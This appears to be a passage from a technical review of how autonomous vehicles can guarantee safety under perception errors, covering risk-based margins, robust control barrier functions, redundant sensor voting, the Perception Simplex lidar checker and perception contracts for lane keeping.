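Worst-case margins become unusable when perception errors have no sharp limit. Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, accept a small risk instead. Their method uses repeated worst-case calculations to find the distance the car should apply, given the uncertainty about other road users and a risk threshold. The threshold limits the probability that the RSS distance for the true state is longer than the applied distance.

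A simplified version of the running example shows what the threshold does. Suppose the front car's true speed follows a bell curve around the reported 25 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second.

| Accepted risk that the gap is too short | Required gap, bell curve only | Required gap, if 1 in 1,000 such cars is really stationary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 57.4 m | 57.5 m |
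| 1 in 10,000 | 61.2 m | 89.5 m |
| 1 in a billion | 66.9 m | 89.5 m |

In the middle column, a very large reduction in risk adds less than ten metres to the required distance, because large errors are almost impossible under a bell curve. The last column adds a rare gross error, and the stricter thresholds then require the full distance for a stationary car. The margin therefore depends on how often perception is badly wrong, which is the hardest thing to measure.

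Bernhard and colleagues compared their method with several other safety architectures in a simulated motorway merge. They found that the balance between safety and performance depends on the risk level, which the designer sets, and on how uncertain perception is. The risk level needs to be chosen carefully because small risks add up over many checks. A car that checks its distance every 100 milliseconds makes 36,000 checks an hour. If the distance has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being too short at each check, it will be too short at an average of 3.6 checks an hour. Most of these cases will be harmless, because a crash also requires the front car to brake very hard at that moment.

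*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* avoids feeding probability distributions through the RSS equations, on the grounds that this could cancel much of the benefit of having a proof. This is a strong objection. The proof would still show that a given distance is enough for a given state, but the claim that the car keeps a sufficient distance would become statistical, and only as good as the distribution. A fixed error bound has a similar weakness because someone has to choose it from data, but anyone can see exactly which observation would prove it wrong.

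### A margin inside the controller

RSS checks a distance and then prescribes a manoeuvre, whereas a control barrier function limits the controller's commands continuously. An engineer chooses a function *h* of the state that is positive where the system is safe and zero at the limit, such as the gap minus the required distance. The controller may let *h* fall, but no faster than a fixed multiple *k* of its current value, so the system approaches the limit more and more slowly and does not cross it. A small optimisation program finds the permitted command closest to the planner's command.

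The proof assumes that the controller knows the true state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replace that assumption with a bound *ε* on the error of the estimate. Their condition on the command *u* is:

(rate of change of *h* at the estimated state) − *ε*(*L*₁ + *L*₂|*u*|) ≥ −*k* × (*h* at the estimated state)

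The constants *L*₁ and *L*₂ limit how much the terms of the original condition can change per unit change in the state. The subtracted amount therefore covers the worst true state within *ε* of the estimate. It grows with the size of the command because the effect of a command can also depend on the state. When *ε* is zero, the condition is the same as the original.

Dean and colleagues tested this on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that must balance. When they shifted the measured tilt by a constant 0.2, the standard controller left the safe region and the robust one stayed inside. They got the same result when they estimated position and tilt from camera images, using a model trained on 800 labelled pictures. In the camera test, however, the largest error on the robust controller's run was 0.201, slightly more than the 0.2 limit used to design the controller, so the theorem did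 not strictly cover that run. The perception model was a form of kernel regression, which is much simpler than the neural networks in a self-driving car.

Rearranging the condition also gives the largest error the controller can tolerate in each state. Dean and colleagues use this to decide where to collect training data. In their error model, one part of the error shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples near the current state, so halving that part takes four times as many examples. They acknowledge that the proof needs an error bound that holds in every state, whereas most machine learning research is about average error.

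A larger *ε* also leaves fewer permitted commands, and in some states may leave none. Designers often let the controller break the condition at a high penalty, but then safety is no longer guaranteed. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) address this by counting a state as safe only if a known backup controller can bring the system from there to a region where it can stay safe. The backup plays much the same role as the proper response in RSS. In a simulation where the measured position was off by 0.4 metres, the system left the safe set after three seconds with the ordinary version but not with the robust one. They also ran the method on a real Segway with a stereo camera, and report that the experiments supported the guarantee.

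A worst-case margin can stop a robot from doing its job even when a safe command is always available. In the Delft master's thesis *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, Van Dolderen (2025) simulates a robot that gets stuck in front of a passage it could safely drive through, because the margins around the obstacles on either side block it. Van Dolderen's method uses an error bound that varies from place to place and replaces the single worst-case constants with local ones. When the robot stalls, a supervisor lowers the speed limit and shrinks the margin further by ignoring the steepest of these local values.

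This cut conservatism by up to 68.5% compared with the earlier robust method, without collisions in the simulation. The full guarantee holds only while the supervisor considers all of those values and the perception system never underestimates its own error. Van Dolderen leaves the second condition to whoever supplies the perception system.

### Errors that no margin absorbs

All these methods add margins to measurements of detected objects. When perception misses a car completely, there is no range to shorten and no speed interval to widen. The theorem by Dean and colleagues excludes this case by assuming that the sensor data determine the state uniquely and that the estimate varies continuously with the data. A pedestrian hidden behind a van violates the first assumption, and a detector that drops an object from one image to the next can violate the second.

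Still, a safety margin can absorb a short miss, much as it absorbs a measurement error, if someone can bound how long the miss lasts. The car can then treat the miss as a longer response time. In the running example, allowing for one missed cycle of 100 milliseconds raises the required gap from 50.5 to 54.3 metres, and allowing for a full second of missed detections raises it to about 90 metres.

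A bound on distance works similarly. If perception reliably detects stationary objects only within 60 metres, the car can slow to about 20 metres per second, a speed from which it can stop in that distance. The car is then safe even if it misses everything further away. No such margin protects against a mattress that the network doesn't recognise at any distance.

PURSS partly solves this problem because its set of credible states can include both an empty lane and an obstructed one. The car must then choose an action that is safe in both cases, which usually means slowing down. But this only helps when the perception system's output is uncertain. If the system classifies the lane as empty with high confidence, the set contains only states with an empty lane, and the rule permits full speed.

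The review of perception testing describes a related measure, incurred severity, which compares the worst outcome of the actions chosen under uncertain perception with the worst outcome under a reference system. Its case study covered uncertainty about what kind of road user an object was. The review leaves uncertainty about an object's existence, position and speed to future work.

### Whether a network can set its own margin

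A fixed margin is too large in good conditions and may be too small in bad ones. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) notes that rain and fog can make learned estimates of the distance to the car ahead less accurate. It proposes correcting the perception output whenever the possible true states could compromise safety, so that the controller can stay unchanged. Both varying the margin and correcting the output require an estimate of how large the error might be at the moment. The obvious source is the perception network, since many networks can produce an uncertainty estimate with each detection.

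A perception network's uncertainty estimates come in two kinds. One reflects noise in the data, as when a distant car covers only a few pixels. The other reflects gaps in what the network has learned, and is commonly estimated by training several networks and measuring how much their predictions differ. Either kind must be calibrated before it can be used to set a safety margin, so that predictions made with 99% confidence are correct about 99% of the time.

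Calibration on average is not enough for a safety rule. A network can overestimate its error in sunshine and underestimate it in fog, yet still be calibrated on average. The margin also depends on rare errors, and checking how often they occur takes a lot of data. To support a claim that the error rate is at most 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, an engineer needs about 30,000 independent examples without a failure. For a rate of one in a billion, the engineer needs about three billion.

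There are also sources of error that the network cannot detect from its own output. Czarnecki and Salay list seven influences on perceptual uncertainty:

- an unclear definition of what to detect
- gaps in the situations used for training and testing
- scenes that are hard to read, for example because of distance or darkness
- the limits of the sensors
- mistakes in the labels
- uncertainty about what the model has learned
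- differences between the training data and the real road

In their scheme, run-time confidence measures address the sixth influence. If the people who labelled the data disagreed about whether a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, a network can reproduce one of their answers with high confidence. For the last influence, they suggest software that flags unfamiliar inputs, but Czarnecki wrote in his slides that such detection was far from useful in practice.

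Even reliable uncertainty estimates can be too high to act on. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) discusses wrappers that estimate, during operation, how likely a learned component is to be wrong. In many cases, the estimate is so high that a system acting on it would intervene too often. A car would frequently react to objects that aren't there.

Research on using uncertainty estimates has lagged behind research on producing them. Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, observed that people often justify work on uncertainty by its value for safety, but seldom explain precisely how the two are connected. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025) studies the effect of telling a driving agent how uncertain its perception is, which it still describes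 as an open question. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) concludes that uncertainty methods can flag potentially unreliable outputs but give no deterministic safety guarantee.

That makes them a poor basis for the last check before braking, where one confident mistake is enough to cause a crash. They are better suited to decisions that a car makes well in advance. Czarnecki likewise argues that machine learning cannot yet be assured to the level that collision avoidance requires, but is useful for reducing risk ahead of time. A car whose perception becomes less certain in fog can slow down before it encounters anything. If it then mistakes a stationary car for one moving at its own speed, the error shortens the required gap by 14 metres at 15 metres per second, compared with 39 metres at 25 metres per second.

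## Checking one perception channel against another

A safety margin does not protect a car whose perception confidently reports an empty lane when there is a vehicle in it. Something else has to detect the vehicle, either another learned channel that uses different sensors or a simple checking program that involves no learning. Another learned channel helps only if the two networks seldom fail together. The checking program can come with a proof, but the proof holds only under certain assumptions about the weather, the sensor and the obstacle.

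### A vote among three channels

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three perception subsystems, built separately and on different technologies. Each decides whether the current situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. Because they vote only on danger, the subsystems can disagree about the exact position of a lorry and still agree that the car must brake.

A majority of three is wrong only if at least two channels are wrong in the same way. Let *p* be an upper limit on the probability that a channel has a safety-critical miss in an hour of driving, and let the same limit apply to safety-critical ghosts. If the channels erred independently, any two of them would both miss with a probability of at most *p*². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some overlap by adding a factor *c*:

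P(channels *i* and *j* both miss) ≤ *c* × P(*i* misses) × P(*j* misses) ≤ *cp*²

Three channels form three pairs, and the vote misses a danger only if at least one pair misses it together. The probability of that is at most the sum over the pairs, 3*cp*². The same reasoning gives 3*cp*² for ghosts, so the total is:

P(the vote produces a miss or a ghost) ≤ 6*cp*²

The table shows the bound when each channel makes each kind of error at most once in 100,000 hours. The target in the RSS paper is one in a billion per hour.

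| *c* | Chance that a second channel misses when one does | Bound on errors of the vote, per hour | Hours without a joint miss needed to rule out a higher *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 1 in 100,000 | 6 in 10 billion | 30 billion |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 6 in 100 million | 300 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 6 in a million | 3 million |

To meet the target, *c* can be no higher than about 1.7. Even if two channels fail together in only one case out of a thousand, the bound is 60 times too high.

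The last column uses a standard rule for rare events, which *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) derives for this setting. If an event never occurs in *N* hours of testing, its rate is below 3/*N* per hour with 95% confidence. Showing that a single channel misses at most once in 100,000 hours therefore takes 300,000 hours without a miss, in line with the RSS paper's claim that data "of the order of 10⁵" hours is enough. But testing each channel separately reveals almost nothing about *c*. To rule out a *c* above 100, an engineer has to show that two channels miss together less than once in 100 million hours. This takes 300 million hours without a joint miss, as much as a million average Americans drive in a year.

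Showing that *c* is below 1.7 would take about 18 billion hours, while testing the complete system against the target would take only 3 billion. Gottschalk and co-authors conclude more generally that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system. So the vote saves data only if engineers assume that the channels are nearly independent.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend the assumption on physical grounds. Radar works in bad weather, but irrelevant metal objects can confuse it, while a camera has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but they argue that it makes the camera miss objects and the lidar detect ghosts, and the formula counts misses and ghosts separately. If two channels both detect ghosts in heavy fog, the car will already be driving slowly, so an unnecessary emergency stop is not very dangerous.

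The argument about fog is weaker than the one about radar, because fog also shortens the range of lidar. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim et al., 2022) estimates that haze cuts that range tenfold and dense fog a hundredfold. The camera and the lidar can therefore both miss the same stationary car in fog.

### Evidence on joint failures

Networks that use different sensors may still make the same mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small image classifiers and measured the correlation between their errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always occur on the same images. On handwritten letters, the correlation was 0.71 for two networks trained on the same images and 0.58 for two trained on separate images. Changing the network's design or its random starting point made almost no difference.

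Training networks specifically to fail on different pictures brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. Giving the networks different inputs worked better. When five networks were each given images of three-dimensional digits from a different angle, as a simple stand-in for different sensors, the average correlation was about 0.25.

Even a correlation of 0.25 is far too high for the voting scheme. When *p* is small, the probability that two channels fail together is roughly *ρp* + *p*², where *ρ* is the correlation. With *p* at one in 100,000, a *c* of 100 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.001. A correlation of 0.25 corresponds to a *c* of 25,000, which raises the limit on the vote to 1.5 errors in 100,000 hours. The limit for a single channel, counting both misses and ghosts, is 2 in 100,000 hours, so the other two channels would add very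 little.

Gottschalk and colleagues tested their networks on handwritten digits and say that the results do not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar. The two networks' errors coincided almost perfectly on the eighth of the images where they were most confident, compared with a correlation of between 0.23 and 0.45 on the eighth where they were least confident. This is still worrying for driving, because channels good enough for a car would be confident most of the time.

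In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) tested a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on 187,544 labelled objects from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings from real sensors. The table gives the percentage of objects each detector found.

| Objects | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8 | 8.6 | 22.4 | 31.2 |
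| Within 10 metres | 70.9 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 5.2 |
| Beyond 50 metres | 19.1 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 58.3 |
| Pedestrians, at any distance | 28.4 | 13.7 | 20.8 | 37.1 |

Within 10 metres, the camera detector missed 18.7% of the objects and the lidar detector missed 15.6%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 2.9%. They actually both missed 5.2%, so *c*, the ratio of the two figures, was about 1.8. This low value is only weakly reassuring, because with error rates this high *c* could not have been much above 5 even if the errors had overlapped completely. For channels that each make one error in 100,000 hours, *c* could be as high as 100,000. The camera also missed a third of the nearby objects that the lidar missed, which may be more informative than *c*. If that share stayed the same at the lower error rate, *c* would be over 30,000, but no one has the data to say whether it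 would.

These figures also overstate the danger. They come from single moments, without the tracking that lets a car remember an object it has just seen, and they count a detection as a miss if its outline overlaps too little with the labelled one. Still, Cao and colleagues found that both detectors missed 82% of distant pedestrians with few laser points on them. Small, faraway objects are hard for any sensor to detect, and this is a shared cause of failure that we rule out if we assume the detectors fail independently.

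Adding radar as the third voter may not help. *TransCAR* (2023) reports that the radars on the nuScenes car missed 36% of cars and 78% of pedestrians, partly because they were mounted low and had a narrow vertical field of view. When the radar misses a pedestrian, a two-out-of-three vote succeeds only if the camera and the lidar both detect them, which is less likely than either one detecting them alone. Newer radars are better, but any third sensor that often misses objects creates the same problem. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by which capabilities and failure conditions it covers rather than by the number of sensors.

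Some shared causes barely appear in the data. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that public datasets of difficult driving mostly cover bad weather and contain few hardware, calibration and software faults, and few combinations of faults. The team released a toolkit that adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded camera, lidar and radar data. An engineer can use it to find out whether a given fault defeats two channels at once, but not how often such faults occur on the road, which is what *c* depends on.

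### Mobileye's two channels

Most self-driving systems combine their sensor data before they detect anything. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that the sensors in a single combined channel overlap but are not independent. If mud covers the front camera, a system designed around three sensors probably cannot continue with only the other two.

Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two separate perception subsystems, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Each builds a complete model of the surroundings, and the company has developed a test car that drives on each subsystem alone. In the finished product, the camera subsystem is the primary one, and the radar and lidar subsystem is meant to lengthen the time between failures. *AV safety demands true redundancy* adds that Mobileye applies the RSS rules to each model separately, so a car missing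 from one model can still trigger the rules in the other.

Combining sensors early generally improves detection, so keeping them separate sacrifices some accuracy. On the nuScenes benchmark, Cao and colleagues' camera detector scored 55.0% and their lidar detector 65.5%, while four detectors that combine both sensors scored between 67.3% and 72.1%. But separate channels make testing easier for Mobileye. The company says that a system that combines sensors early needs hundreds of millions of hours of validation data after every software update, while tens of thousands of hours are enough for its separate channels.

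That saving depends on the independence assumption. In describing its safety methodology, Mobileye states that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' probabilities, which amounts to setting *c* to 1. Two channels that each miss once in 10,000 hours would then miss together once in 100 million hours. If *c* were 100, they would miss together once in a million hours.

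With two channels there is no majority, so the designer must also decide what the car does when they disagree. If it brakes whenever either channel reports danger, it will rarely miss a danger, since both channels would have to miss it, but it will brake for the ghost detections of both. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (2025) reports the same objection for three sensors, where braking whenever any one of them triggers it triples the unnecessary braking. Voting also doesn't work for decisions that aren't yes-or-no, such as which way to steer. Mobileye instead uses an arrangement it calls Primary-Guardian-Fallback. As the names suggest, one subsystem drives, another checks it, and a third takes over if the check fails. The arrangement is meant to keep the failure of any single subsystem from causing an accident, so how often two of them fail together still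 matters.

### A checker that is not learned

The simplex architecture can avoid the need to estimate *c*. In its original form, a sophisticated controller runs a machine, and a simple, verified controller takes over when the machine approaches its limits. The simple controller can be much less capable because it only has to keep the machine safe. But both controllers normally rely on the same measurements, so the arrangement fails if perception misses a car.

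Bansal and colleagues apply the same division of labour to perception. In their design, the "mission layer" is a complete self-driving program, Baidu's Apollo 5.0, with its neural networks. The "safety layer" runs beside it and finds obstacles with Depth Clustering, a geometric lidar algorithm that involves no training. Each time either layer updates its list of obstacles, the safety layer goes through three steps:

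1. It checks whether each obstacle it has found is covered by something on the mission layer's list. If so, it leaves that obstacle to the mission layer.
2. If an obstacle is not covered, it works out where the obstacle could be by the time the car has stopped, and whether the car's path crosses that region.
3. If the path does cross it, the safety layer brakes. Otherwise it does nothing.

The checker addresses only obstacles that the networks failed to report. Bansal and colleagues chose this focus because missed obstacles recur in the published investigations of fatal crashes.

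Restricting the task in this way lets it be done without machine learning. To reach its destination without a collision, a car has to stay out of all the space that obstacles occupy. Bansal and colleagues show that this condition depends only on the combined occupied area, not on which part is a lorry and which a pedestrian. Object classes still help the car predict what others will do and drive smoothly.

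The checker can ignore other details too. An obstacle's height matters only if the car could pass underneath. A vehicle hidden behind a wall does not matter as long as the checker detects the wall. As with the RSS distance rule, only overestimates of distance need a strict limit. The checker needs only a distance, with a bounded error, and a line on the road that the car must not cross.

### From laser beams to a speed limit

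A typical lidar has a vertical stack of lasers that spins. At each angle it records a column of points, the lowest of which should lie on the road just in front of the car. Depth Clustering moves up the column, calculating the slope between each point and the next. The slope is close to zero on a flat road and close to 90 degrees on the back of a car. If the slope changes by more than a threshold, here 10 degrees, the algorithm treats that point and all those above it as part of an obstacle. It misses an obstacle when it labels the obstacle's points as road.

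Each step is simple geometry, so Bansal and colleagues could work out exactly when that happens. They call the result a detectability model. The beam from a laser mounted at height *H* and pointing down at an angle *ξ* is at height *H* − *D* tan *ξ* after travelling a horizontal distance *D*, so the beam angles determine which beams hit an obstacle of a given height.

Suppose the lidar is 2.2 metres above the road, with beams pointing 2.7, 3.0 and 3.3 degrees downwards, and a box with a vertical face stands 40 metres away. The steepest beam hits the road about two metres in front of the box. At the box's distance, the middle beam is 10 centimetres above the road and the shallowest is 31 centimetres above it. If the box is 20 centimetres tall, only the middle beam hits it. The slope from the last point on the road to the point on the box is about 3 degrees, so the algorithm classifies the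 box as road. If the box is 35 centimetres tall, two beams hit it, one directly above the other, and the slope between those two points is 90 degrees.

Two beams on a vertical face are always enough for detection, because at least one of the two changes in slope must be 45 degrees or more. A single beam is enough only if the slope up to it exceeds the threshold. Bansal and colleagues extend the model to tilted faces, obstacles with a gap beneath them, sloping roads and small errors in the measured range. For the lidar on Waymo's recording cars, the minimum detectable height was below half a metre in every case they plotted, out to the sensor's full range of 75 metres.

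The model also works in reverse. If a regulator decides that cars must detect everything taller than some height, the model gives the distance within which the algorithm is certain to detect it. Subtract a small margin and call the result *D*. The car must be able to stop within *D*, so with a delay *L* and a deceleration *a*, its speed *v* must satisfy *vL* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *D*. The highest permitted speed is:

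*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

Below that speed, the theorem guarantees that the car will not hit a stationary obstacle of the required height, even if the neural networks never report it. The guarantee depends on conditions on the lidar beams, which an engineer can examine one at a time, rather than on perception being correct.

Bansal and colleagues calculate a speed limit of 17.71 metres per second (64 km/h) for their simulated car, assuming braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.01 seconds and obstacles at least 75 centimetres tall. This limit implies a *D* of about 21 metres, much shorter than the simulated lidar's 100-metre range, because the lidar's 32 beams spread apart with distance. At the 25 metres per second used in the earlier examples, the car would need to be sure of detecting an obstacle 42 metres away. A lidar with more beams would raise the limit.

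The delay looks too short, because Bansal and colleagues measured worst-case computing times of 38 milliseconds for detecting obstacles and 10 milliseconds for handling faults, or 48 in total. A 48-millisecond delay lowers the limit only slightly, to 17.4 metres per second.

### Tests on recordings and in simulation

To test the algorithm on real data, Bansal and colleagues picked 16 clear-weather scenes at random from Waymo's public recordings. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles, of which 7,565 were outside the lidar's blind zone near the car and posed a risk of collision. The algorithm had to find each one, cover at least 75% of its width, and not overestimate its distance by more than 10 centimetres plus 5%.

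An automatic comparison passed 7,402 of them, and the researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 of these to labels that were larger than the real object or out of place. In the remaining 10, the algorithm had split one vehicle into two parts. The researchers concluded that the algorithm had missed nothing.

This result is good but much weaker evidence than the theorem. The 7,565 cases are not independent, since many show the same vehicle a fraction of a second later. Even if they were, finding no misses would show only that the miss rate is below about 1 in 2,500. The test is more useful as a check that real lidar data match the geometric predictions, at least in clear weather.

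The researchers tested the whole arrangement in simulation. A car started at 5 to 40 metres per second, with a stationary vehicle 10 to 100 metres ahead in its path. They deleted the stationary vehicle from the mission layer's output, so only the safety layer could respond. For comparison, they ran the same situations with the mission layer alone in control, and with the brakes on from the start, which is the best any system could do. Ten repetitions of each combination gave 2,400 runs.

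At starting speeds below the limit of 17.71 metres per second, the outcomes with the hidden vehicle were the same as with braking from the start, so the only collisions were those that immediate braking could not have prevented. Above the limit, there were more collisions than with braking from the start, though the car sometimes still stopped in time. These results agree with the theorem, but only three of the eight starting speeds were below the limit, and every run used the same simple scene.

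### Where the guarantee stops

Weather is the most serious restriction. The detectability model assumes that each laser pulse returns from the first solid object it meets, but fog, smoke, dust and rain interfere with this, as do highly reflective, transparent or absorbent surfaces. The next table shows the speed formula's results for the simulated car under different conditions, using Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb for the loss of range.

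| Conditions | Guaranteed stopping distance needed | Highest speed with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air, dry road | 21.1 m | 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) |
| Clear air, wet road with braking at 4 m/s² | 21.1 m | 12.9 m/s (47 km/h) |
| Haze, lidar range cut to 10 m | 9.9 m | 12.1 m/s (44 km/h) |
| Dense fog, lidar range cut to 1 m | – | None |

No speed is safe in dense fog, because the algorithm must detect a patch of road in front of the obstacle and the simulated lidar's lowest beam first reaches the road 3.9 metres away. Extra lidars mounted lower on the car could cover that zone, but fog would shorten their range too.

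Obstacles must also be large enough for the lidar to detect. At 75 metres, the Waymo lidar can detect an obstacle only if it is at least about 17 centimetres wide, which is not very restrictive. Height matters more, because a mattress lying flat could go undetected until the car is fairly close. The guarantee covers the mattress only if it meets the minimum height in the regulation. A lower minimum covers more objects but forces the car to drive more slowly.

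The theorem covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, not an oncoming car or a cyclist who enters the lane from the side, although early braking would usually make those collisions less severe. The safety layer can only brake, and only for obstacles that the mission layer has not reported. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps into the road. The safety layer brakes if the mission layer's networks miss the deer. Otherwise it leaves the response to the mission layer, even if that means hitting the deer, because that may be better than swerving into another vehicle.

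Finally, the proof covers missed obstacles but not false ones. Depth Clustering has further steps that filter out noise and draw the boundaries of objects, but the detectability model omits them. The test on Waymo's recordings did not count false alarms either. When the simulated car drove past a vehicle in the next lane, the safety layer caused some extra braking, with little effect on the car's speed. More things can cause false lidar detections on a real road. For example, the networks may correctly ignore spray from a truck while the checker treats it as an obstacle, and the design lets the checker override the networks.

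*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) raises a related objection to simple laser checks. A factory robot can reasonably stop for anything within its braking distance, but a car that did so would stop far too often. The car has to brake fully for a pedestrian but may need to slow only a little for a moving vehicle, and a laser alone cannot tell them apart. Perception Simplex avoids much of this problem by not intervening when the networks have detected the object. The problem remains when the two layers disagree and the networks are right.

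### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of checker monitors the neural network rather than looking for obstacles, and raises an alarm when the network's input or output looks abnormal. Ferreira and colleagues review this work and distinguish several kinds of abnormal input. The input can show something new, such as a dog when the network has no category for dogs. It can be a degraded view of something familiar, because of snow or a faulty camera. It can show a known object in an unusual form, such as an overturned truck. Or someone may have altered the scene deliberately, for instance by painting lines on the road that the network will detect as lane markings.

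Much of the research tries to detect whether an input differs from the training data. Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging monitors instead by how many wrong outputs they catch, because a network often handles an unfamiliar scene correctly and sometimes fails on a familiar one. An overturned truck poses no problem for a braking rule if the network reports it as an obstacle. A pedestrian in ordinary clothes on an ordinary street is a problem if the network misses them, and a monitor that checks only for unfamiliar inputs will not flag the error.

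The results of such a test may apply only to the network tested. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) looks for uncertainty thresholds that separate wrong lidar detections from correct ones. It covers one detector design and one object class, cars, and concludes that its figures are specific to those detectors. A manufacturer would have to repeat the test on data from the roads and conditions its product is meant for.

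The same study shows why this kind of monitor is poorly suited to catching missed objects. Its monitor runs four versions of a network and measures how much they disagree about each detection, but every comparison starts from a box drawn by the first version. If the first version misses a car, there is no box to compare and therefore no uncertainty score, even if the other three versions detected the car.

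Like uncertainty estimates, monitors seem more promising for conditions that last, such as fog, a dirty lens or a misaligned sensor. Combining sensors can hide such faults. Possenti and colleagues note that methods robust to a degraded sensor do not necessarily identify which sensor is at fault. Perception Simplex needs such a monitor because its speed limit depends on the lidar's current range, and Bansal and colleagues leave the detection of fog and smoke to other methods. If the monitor fails to detect haze, the speed limit will stay at 64 km/h when the guarantee holds only up to 44 km/h.

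## Writing a contract for the perception module

Bansal and colleagues worked out in advance when their geometric lidar algorithm would detect obstacles correctly, but no one can do this for a neural network that finds lanes in camera images. An engineer would first have to define which arrays of pixels show that the car is half a metre left of the lane's centre, in any light and on any road surface. Hsieh, Li and colleagues point out in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* that a lane is hard to define by pixel brightness. The requirement for the whole car is much easier to state, since the car only has to stay in its lane.

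*Perception with Guarantees* (2026) notes that tools for verifying neural networks mostly prove local robustness, which means that the network's output hardly changes when a given image is altered slightly. If a robust network puts the lane in the wrong place in the original image, it will make the same mistake in all the altered ones.

A perception contract specifies which network outputs are acceptable for a given true position of the car, without defining a lane in pixels. Engineers find these outputs by working backwards from what the controller can tolerate. "You don't need perfect perception," the roboticist Luca Carlone says in Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*.

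### Conformance and correctness

The definitions below follow *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, with the symbols adapted to the ones used earlier.

| Term | Symbol | In lane keeping |
|---|---|---|
| True state | *s* | The car's offset from the lane's centre, and its heading |
| Environment | *e* | Light, weather, road surface and anything else that changes the image |
| Perception function | *ŝ* = *φ*(*s*, *e*) | Camera and network together, which output an estimated offset and heading |
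| Controller | *u* = *g*(*ŝ*) | The rule that turns the estimate into a steering angle |
| Motion of the car | next *s* = *f*(*s*, *u*) | Where the car is one time step later |
| Invariant set | *R* | Safe states that the car never leaves if perception is perfect |
| Contract | *M*(*s*) | The set of outputs that perception may give in true state *s* |

A contract has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** *φ*(*s*, *e*) is in *M*(*s*), for every state *s* in *R* and every environment *e* that the contract covers.
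- **Correctness:** *f*(*s*, *g*(*ŝ*)) is in *R*, for every state *s* in *R* and every output *ŝ* in *M*(*s*).

If both hold, a car that starts in *R* stays there. Conformance ensures that the contract allows the first output, and correctness ensures that acting on that output keeps the car in *R*. The same argument applies to every later step.

Engineers can prove the correctness condition because it involves only the controller and the car's motion, which they can write as equations. The conformance condition covers everything that is hard to describe, including images, weather and the network. A stricter contract makes it easier to prove the car safe but is harder for the network to meet. No network can meet a contract that allows only perfect outputs, and one that allows every output does not keep the car safe.

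### A lane-keeping example

Suppose a lane is 4 metres wide, which makes its half-width 2 metres, and the car is 2 metres wide. The car stays in the lane as long as its centre is within 1 metre of the lane's centre, and those positions form the invariant set. Once a second, perception reports the offset *ŷ*, and the car moves back by half of it. If the true offset is *y*, the next one is:

next *y* = *y* − *ŷ*/2

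With perfect perception, the offset halves every second. When the true offset is *y* metres, the contract requires the reported offset to be between 2*y* − 2 and 2*y* + 2, which keeps the next offset between −1 and 1 metre.

| True offset | Reports that keep the car in its lane | Largest error allowed in either direction | The same, if the heading may also be wrong by 4° | Largest error allowed if the offset must never grow |
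|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −2.0 to 2.0 m | 2.0 m | 1.6 m | 0 m |
| 0.2 m | −1.6 to 2.4 m | 1.8 m | 1.4 m | 0.2 m |
| 0.5 m | −1.0 to 3.0 m | 1.5 m | 1.1 m | 0.5 m |
| 1.0 m | 0 to 4.0 m | 1.0 m | 0.6 m | 1.0 m |

When the car is in the middle of the lane, the perception module's position estimate can be wrong by 2 metres without causing the car to leave the lane. At the edge, the estimate can be wrong by only 1 metre, because an estimate on the wrong side of the centre line would cause the car to steer out of the lane. A single error bound for all positions, like those used for safety margins, would therefore have to be 1 metre.

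The fourth column assumes a speed of 2.8 metres per second, at which a heading error of 4 degrees shifts the car sideways by about 20 centimetres in a second. At 25 metres per second the shift would be 1.7 metres, and the car could leave its lane whatever offset the network reported. A contract therefore holds only for one controller and one range of speeds. An engineer who changes either has to prove correctness again, even if the network stays the same.

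The last column shows the effect of a stricter invariant. Engineers often prove that a controller is safe by showing that its tracking error never grows. Under that requirement, a car exactly in the middle of the lane can tolerate no perception error, since any error moves it off centre. Hsieh and colleagues found that their contracts therefore fitted the real network worst when the car was centred and pointing straight ahead, which is when it is safest. The mismatch near the centre disappeared when they required only that the tracking error stay below a fixed limit.

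### Learning contracts from images

The example is simple enough to solve by hand. Real contracts cover offset and heading together, and a real network's errors vary from one part of the lane to another, so researchers compute contracts from labelled images.

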